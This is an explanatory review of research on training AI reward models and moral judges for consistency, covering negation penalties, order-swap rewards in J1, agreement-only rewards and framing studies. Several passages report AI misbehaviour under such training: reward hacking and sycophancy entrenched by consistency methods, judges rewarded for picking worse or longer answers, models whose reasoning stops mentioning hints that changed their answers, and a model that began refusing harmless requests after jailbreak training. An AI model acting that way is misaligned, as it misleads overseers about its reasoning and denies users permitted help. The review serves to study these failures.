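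### Penalties for contradictory answers

A similar approach could work for negation. The penalties below are derived from the logic of the questions and have not been tested on moral labels.

A reward model can answer a yes-or-no question by scoring both answers. For a question x₀ and its negated form x₁, the probabilities of "yes" are:

p₀ = σ(r(x₀, yes) − r(x₀, no))

p₁ = σ(r(x₁, yes) − r(x₁, no))

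"Permissible" and "impermissible" are contradictories, so exactly one of the two questions should get a "yes", and the probabilities of "yes", p₀ and p₁, should add up to 1. A natural penalty is the squared difference between their sum and 1, (p₀ + p₁ − 1)².

For contraries such as "should" and "should not", only two "yes" answers are a contradiction. The overlap between two events is at least the amount by which their probabilities exceed 1. If a judge says "yes" to the first question 70% of the time and to the second 50% of the time, it must hold both views at least 20% of the time. The smallest possible overlap is therefore max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1), which can serve as the penalty. The same reasoning applied to two "no" answers covers pairs where at least one answer has to be "yes":

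| Questions | Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible? Is it impermissible? | Exactly one yes | (p₀ + p₁ − 1)² |
| Should the doctor tell them? Should the doctor not tell them? | At most one yes | max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) |
| Is it permissible to tell them? Is it permissible not to? | At least one yes | max(0, 1 − p₀ − p₁) |

Using the wrong row would damage the model. Of the 100 annotators in the earlier example, 30 think telling the parents is required, 50 think it is optional and 20 think it is forbidden. A model that matches them has p₀ = 0.3 and p₁ = 0.2, which add up to less than 1, so the penalty for contraries is zero. If a developer forces the probabilities to add up to 1, the best fit is 0.55 and 0.45, which cannot represent the half of the annotators who think telling is optional. By contrast, the Chinese models in Elkins and Chun's audit, whose rates of agreement with "should"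 and "should not" added up to 116%, would incur a penalty of 0.16.

Both penalties have precedents outside ethics. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the squared form to find a direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They used no labels, so they needed a second penalty to stop the method from assigning 0.5 to everything. That penalty, the square of the smaller probability, favors confident answers. This makes sense for questions like "Are cats mammals?", but it would penalize an even split over a moral dilemma. Their method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

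Li, Gupta and colleagues turned logical rules into training penalties more generally in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019). They list max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) as one of three standard ways to translate "both are true" into numbers, and warn that this family of formulas can give a model too little guidance when rules are complicated. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) favours a version based on multiplication. But for contraries, the product p₀ × p₁ would penalise the coherent annotators above (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), because it treats the two answers as independent. The first formula therefore seems the better choice here, although it misses contradictions that don't show in the totals. For example, it gives no penalty to a judge that says "yes" to both questions 20% of the time and "no" to both otherwise.

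Li and colleagues' model decided whether one sentence contradicts another, a relation that should hold in both directions. When it found a contradiction in one direction, it missed it in the other about 60% of the time. Adding penalties for inconsistent answers on swapped sentences, including 100,000 unlabelled pairs, removed most of these conflicts with no loss of accuracy. The penalties also worked on the pairs without labels, which is encouraging because developers of a moral reward model could likewise write negated questions in bulk without paying anyone to answer them.

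### A constant reward passes every check

A reward model can satisfy every constraint without distinguishing morally better answers from worse ones. Suppose it gives every answer to every question a score of 3. An answer and its paraphrase always have equal scores, so Wu and colleagues' penalty is zero. The gap between T and K is zero in both orders. Every "yes" has a probability of 0.5, and since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, all three negation penalties are also zero.

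The label loss rules out a model that gives every response the same reward. With Bradley-Terry training, such a model has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per label, while a model that gives each correct label a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.11. But if the weight on the consistency penalties is too high, a model's rewards can still move partway toward a constant.

Suppose a model's score is w times a feature that measures how well an answer avoids harm. The feature is 1 for the original answer and 1 + d for its paraphrase, because the model detects harm slightly differently in the two texts. If the annotators' score is 1, Wu and colleagues' loss becomes:

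(w − 1)² + αw²d²

The best weight is w = 1/(1 + αd²). With α = 10, a difference of 0.1 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.91, and a difference of 0.3 lowers it to 0.53. The ranking of answers can change because the penalty doesn't shrink every feature's weight by the same factor. Features that barely change under paraphrase, such as the approximate length of the answer, keep nearly all their weight. The penalty can therefore shift weight from a relevant feature that the model measures imperfectly towards an irrelevant one that it measures reliably. This might contribute to the loss of accuracy on Safety, though Wu and colleagues didn't test for it.

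A constant reward scores 100% on equivalent pairs, so developers also need the earlier safeguard of holding back cases in which one important fact changes. On these morally different pairs, they can check whether the gap between the options' rewards moves in the same direction as the annotators' judgments, and by a similar amount. A constant reward fails this check because its gap is always zero.

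The same test can guide the choice of α. Li and colleagues chose their penalty weights using only accuracy on held-out labels, but ordinary labels may contain few pairs that differ in a single morally relevant fact. A developer could instead raise α in steps and stop when the model's response to such pairs begins to weaken, even if its flip rate on the equivalent pairs is still falling.

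## Rewarding consistency during reinforcement learning

A consistency penalty needs a score or a probability. Many newer judges produce neither, because they write out their reasoning and then name the better answer. Developers train these judges by reinforcement learning. The judge answers the same question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward can depend on whether the judge names the same winner when the order of the two answers is swapped.

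Reasoning alone doesn't remove position bias. RRM-7B reasons before every verdict, but *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on one test varied by 46.2 percentage points depending on the order of the answers.

### Being right in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of two sizes to reason about a pair of answers and then pick one. They made 22,000 pairs with a known winner. For 17,000 chat requests, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request, and the worse answer was a response to that version. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer reached the wrong result. They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, and the judge made five attempts at each. The training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt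 with the average for its group.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared two rewards. One gives the judge a point for each correct verdict. The other, stricter reward gives a point only if the judge is right in both orders. These are the results for the smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, on 12,700 pairs of answers that a program can check:

| Training | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
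|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Point per correct verdict, one order of each pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Point per correct verdict, both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Point only if right in both orders | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference to flips, while the stricter reward reduced them by 8 points. But average accuracy didn't rise, so the judge became steadier without getting better at telling which answer was right. If average accuracy stays the same, every flip that turns into two correct verdicts has to be balanced by one that turns into two wrong ones. The accuracies in the two orders imply that the share of pairs the judge got wrong both times rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. (The flip rates imply a smaller rise, from about 24% to 27%.)

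The reward may explain this. A judge that can't tell which answer is better has to guess, either by position or by some feature of the answers, such as their length. Guessing by position never earns the stricter reward because it is never right in both orders, while guessing by length earns it whenever the longer answer is better. The reward therefore favors guessing by features such as length over guessing by position.

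On JudgeBench, a harder test, the stricter reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, but with only 350 pairs, the gain could be due to chance. Using a larger model helped more than the stricter reward. Trained with a reward of one point per correct verdict, the judge with 70 billion parameters was right in both orders on 61.2% of the checkable pairs and flipped its verdict on 21.9%.

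Whitehouse and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. The order of the answers can't affect its verdict, but it gave both answers the same score on 9.4% of the checkable pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the best pairwise judge of that size got 43.9% right in both orders. But if each tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy.

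*MJ1* (2026) uses a reward like J1's to train a judge of images and text. *J4R* (2025) links the two orders of each pair during training, because a judge that treats them as separate examples cannot learn that they belong together.

### Agreement without an answer key

Developers could make easy moral pairs in the same way, for instance by having a model write a needlessly cruel alternative. But no such trick can produce a known winner for a real dilemma like the doctor's, where the only thing left to reward is agreement. The difference matters a great deal. These are the average rewards for five judges, if the longer answer is better half the time:

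| Judge | Point per correct verdict | Point if right in both orders | Point if the orders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the better answer and picks it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the worse answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding agreement alone removes position bias just as well as J1's reward. But it also gives the maximum reward to a judge that chooses answers by length, and to one that always picks the worse answer.

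Adding a consistency reward to a correctness reward can also favor a judge that is wrong in both orders over one that is right in only one. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a verdict +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, plus λ if it matches the verdict in the other order and −λ if it doesn't. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a judge that is wrong in both orders gets −1 + λ per verdict, while a judge that is right in only one order gets −λ on average. The first judge therefore gets more reward if λ is above 0.5. Under J1's reward, both get zero.

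Agreement alone can still improve a judge that is usually right. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges without human labels. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, and a program combines their average with the average of the pair's labels from earlier in training to produce a new label. Verdicts that match the new label earn a reward, plus a small bonus if their written reasons resemble the others. Across five tests, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter judge rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for similar training on labelled data. For a smaller judge, accuracy in both orders on JudgeBench rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, although the reward did not involve comparing the two orders.

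This works because a majority is more reliable than a single verdict if each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. A judge that is right 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, will have a correct majority in eight attempts 81% of the time and a wrong one 6% of the time. On a question where the judge is wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 81% of the time and right 6% of the time, and training will make the mistake more certain. Liang and colleagues could check which of these happened more often because their tests have answer keys, which sets of moral dilemmas lack.

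In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in known ways and then applied seven consistency methods that need no labels. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became less common in 63% of runs, but sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer) became less common in only 25%. Their explanation is that the hacks varied from one response to the next, while the sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, so training for consistency reduced the hacks and reinforced the template.

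Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without post-training but hardly changed in the chatbot versions. The pattern is still worrying for moral judges. A settled preference for inaction, for example, satisfies order and negation invariance, so a reward for agreement would not discourage it and might strengthen it.

### Making a model ignore part of the prompt

Developers can also train a model to respond consistently to two wordings of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired plain questions with versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They had each model answer the plain question, then trained it to give the same response to the other version. This is supervised training on the model's own responses, not reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 27B resisted the wrong suggestion 67.8% of the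 time before training and 79.5% after, with no loss of accuracy on plain questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%.

The same method cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, so it had also started to treat some harmless requests like harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to how they chose among training runs, and expect adding harmless examples to help.

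These results are only indirect evidence about framing, because the questions had correct answers and one prompt in each pair was clearly the plain one. Irpan and colleagues also kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, since training on the others could make the model consistently unsafe. In the doctor's case, "breaking a promise" and "letting the parents know" both describe telling the parents, and neither is obviously the neutral version.

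Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, offer a reward that doesn't need a plain version. Suppose a judge picks T (telling the parents) with probability p under one wording, and the target rate is p*, which can be the average over all wordings. Each attempt then earns:

−(p − p*)(t − p)

where t is 1 if the judge picked T and 0 if it picked K (keeping the confidence). If the judge picks T 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, the target is 60%. Under the wording with 80%, picking T earns −0.04 and picking K earns 0.16. Under the wording with 40%, picking T earns 0.12 and picking K earns −0.08. Both rates move towards 60%, whether or not 60% is a sensible rate.

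Imran and colleagues tested this reward only with a plain prompt as the target. For kinds of misleading hints absent from training, it reduced the hints' influence at least as well as Irpan and colleagues' method did, and it left the models' reasoning more honest. Models trained to copy their whole response to the plain prompt became less likely to mention a hint even when it had changed their answer. A moral judge trained that way might give reasons that don't reveal a frame's influence on its judgment.

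*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods, including these two, on two small models. The models learned to ignore hints that named the correct answer about as much as hints that named a wrong one. The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. One method removed 82% of the harmful influence of hints placed before the answer options, as in training, but only 17% for equally strong hints placed after them. One model seemed to resist hints partly because it had come to favor answering "D". For moral cases, the main concern is that models also learn to ignore useful hints. A remark such as "my friend asked me not to tell anyone" may be pressure from the user or a relevant reason, and these methods don't teach a model to tell the difference.

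### Arguing about dilemmas from novels

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on moral judgment. It tests whether a model rewarded for arguing well about dilemmas also judges them better. A language model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated the competing duties into logical statements. A logic solver then kept the 156 dilemmas in which either duty could be fulfilled but not both.

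Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, argued each dilemma from five ethical theories in turn, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, for a total of 780 prompts. Training had four steps:

1. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt.
2. The same model compared all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons, and named the better argument overall. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
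3. A program estimated each argument's strength from these results and subtracted a penalty if the argument was longer than the others.
4. Training made an argument more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven. It adjusted only the visible answer, not the reasoning before it.

The formula for strength extends Bradley-Terry to allow ties:

P(a beats b) = e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + ν e^s(b))

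Here s(a) and s(b) are the strengths of the two arguments, and ν is a number above 1 that allows for ties. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%.

This reward is for the quality of an argument, and the model received none for giving the same moral verdict when two options were swapped or for being consistent as a judge. Scoring a comparison as a tie when the judge's choice flipped with the order of the arguments only stopped position bias from deciding which argument won.

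De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three collections that it hadn't trained on. MoralChoice asks for a choice between two actions, and 680 of its scenarios are ambiguous. ELEPHANT contains 1,391 posts asking for personal advice. MORABLES asks for the moral of a fable, with five options. As a comparison, they also left the model untrained and put four chosen examples of good answers in the prompt:

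| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Siding with the narrator whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable run |

Training more than halved the flips and made the advice much more direct, but it didn't improve the model's judgments on the other measures. The model sided with the narrator about as often as before and accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and its accuracy on fables fell by 3.1 points.

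The examples in the prompt reduced flips more than training did and also made the model less likely to side with the narrator, but they greatly increased its acceptance of the user's framing. Because the dilemmas and the advice posts had different examples in their prompts, the figures in the last column don't show that the examples that cut flips also caused the acceptance. Low flip rates are evidently easy to get, since even four random examples cut flips to 4.3%, while acceptance of framing on the advice posts rose to 81.4%.

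De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach a verdict, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one the user supplies. This fits the changes in the model's writing, which used "must" and "should" much more and "because" and "although" less. In the training data, the reward also favoured "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured.

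### More consistent in one role and less in another

The same model wrote and compared the arguments, so training also changed how it judged. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people. The share of pairs for which it failed to name the same winner in both orders rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% after. Pairs where it switched winners rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, and the rest of the failures were declared ties. On pairs where it named a consistent winner both before and after training, it agreed with people about 82% of the time in both cases.

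The same training made the model less sensitive to order when choosing between actions but more sensitive when comparing arguments. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a low flip rate on dilemmas will also produce order-invariant preference labels.

Consistency and accuracy sometimes improve together, however. Gemma-4 31B, a larger model, left 10.7% of the same pairs unresolved, compared with 33.5% for the small model before training. When their choices were consistent, the two models matched human judgments about equally often (80.4% for the larger model and 78.5% for the small one), and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves consistency. But the larger model was this accurate on many more pairs, including harder ones. If an unresolved pair counts as half right, the larger model's accuracy is 77% and the small model's is 69%.

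### How far the result supports the title

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that consistent verdicts are not necessarily valid. This already follows from logic, but their experiment adds a case in which ordinary training greatly reduced order effects in moral verdicts without improving the measures of validity. A developer who checked only the flip rate would have thought the model's moral judgment had improved.

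The evidence that the model's judgment got worse is weaker. Finding the moral of a fable partly tests reading, and each fable has only one accepted answer. Accepting a user's framing is sometimes correct, and acceptance is hard to measure. Before training, the small model labeled 5.2% of its own answers as accepting the framing, while Gemma-4 31B labeled 54.3% of the same answers that way. The rate rose after training under both scorers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

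The measure of siding with the narrator is another consistency check. ELEPHANT presents each conflict from both sides, and the model fails if it supports the narrator both times. Some of these failures could be reasonable, because each narrator may leave out different facts. But the result suggests that order invariance didn't carry over to a change of perspective. That would be a divergence between two kinds of consistency, as well as between consistency and validity.

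Each version of the training also ran only once, on one small model. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained two variants, one that also adjusted the model's reasoning and one that used invented dilemmas. Both had about the same flip rate as the main version and sided with the narrator 4 to 5 points more often. These results make a fluke less likely, but larger models might respond differently.

No version rewarded order agreement in moral verdicts, which is the biggest gap. The fall in flips seems to be a side effect of making the model more decisive. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the original flips were probably noise, which a more decisive model would also reduce. The greater acceptance of framing and the lower accuracy on fables may come from rewarding persuasive arguments, so they are not evidence that a reward for order agreement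 would do the same damage.

J1 is better evidence about explicit rewards, and it points to a milder problem. It rewarded the judge for being right in both orders, which made verdicts more consistent but left average accuracy unchanged, even though an answer key discouraged wrong verdicts. Without the key, the reward would not favour right verdicts over wrong ones, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to improve unless the judge already favours the right answer on most questions.

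To test this on moral questions, developers could train copies of one model with a reward for order agreement, a reward for argument quality, both, or neither, and repeat each training run several times. The agreement reward would pass if it lowered the flip rate by more than noise could explain and the model still changed its verdict when an important fact changed.
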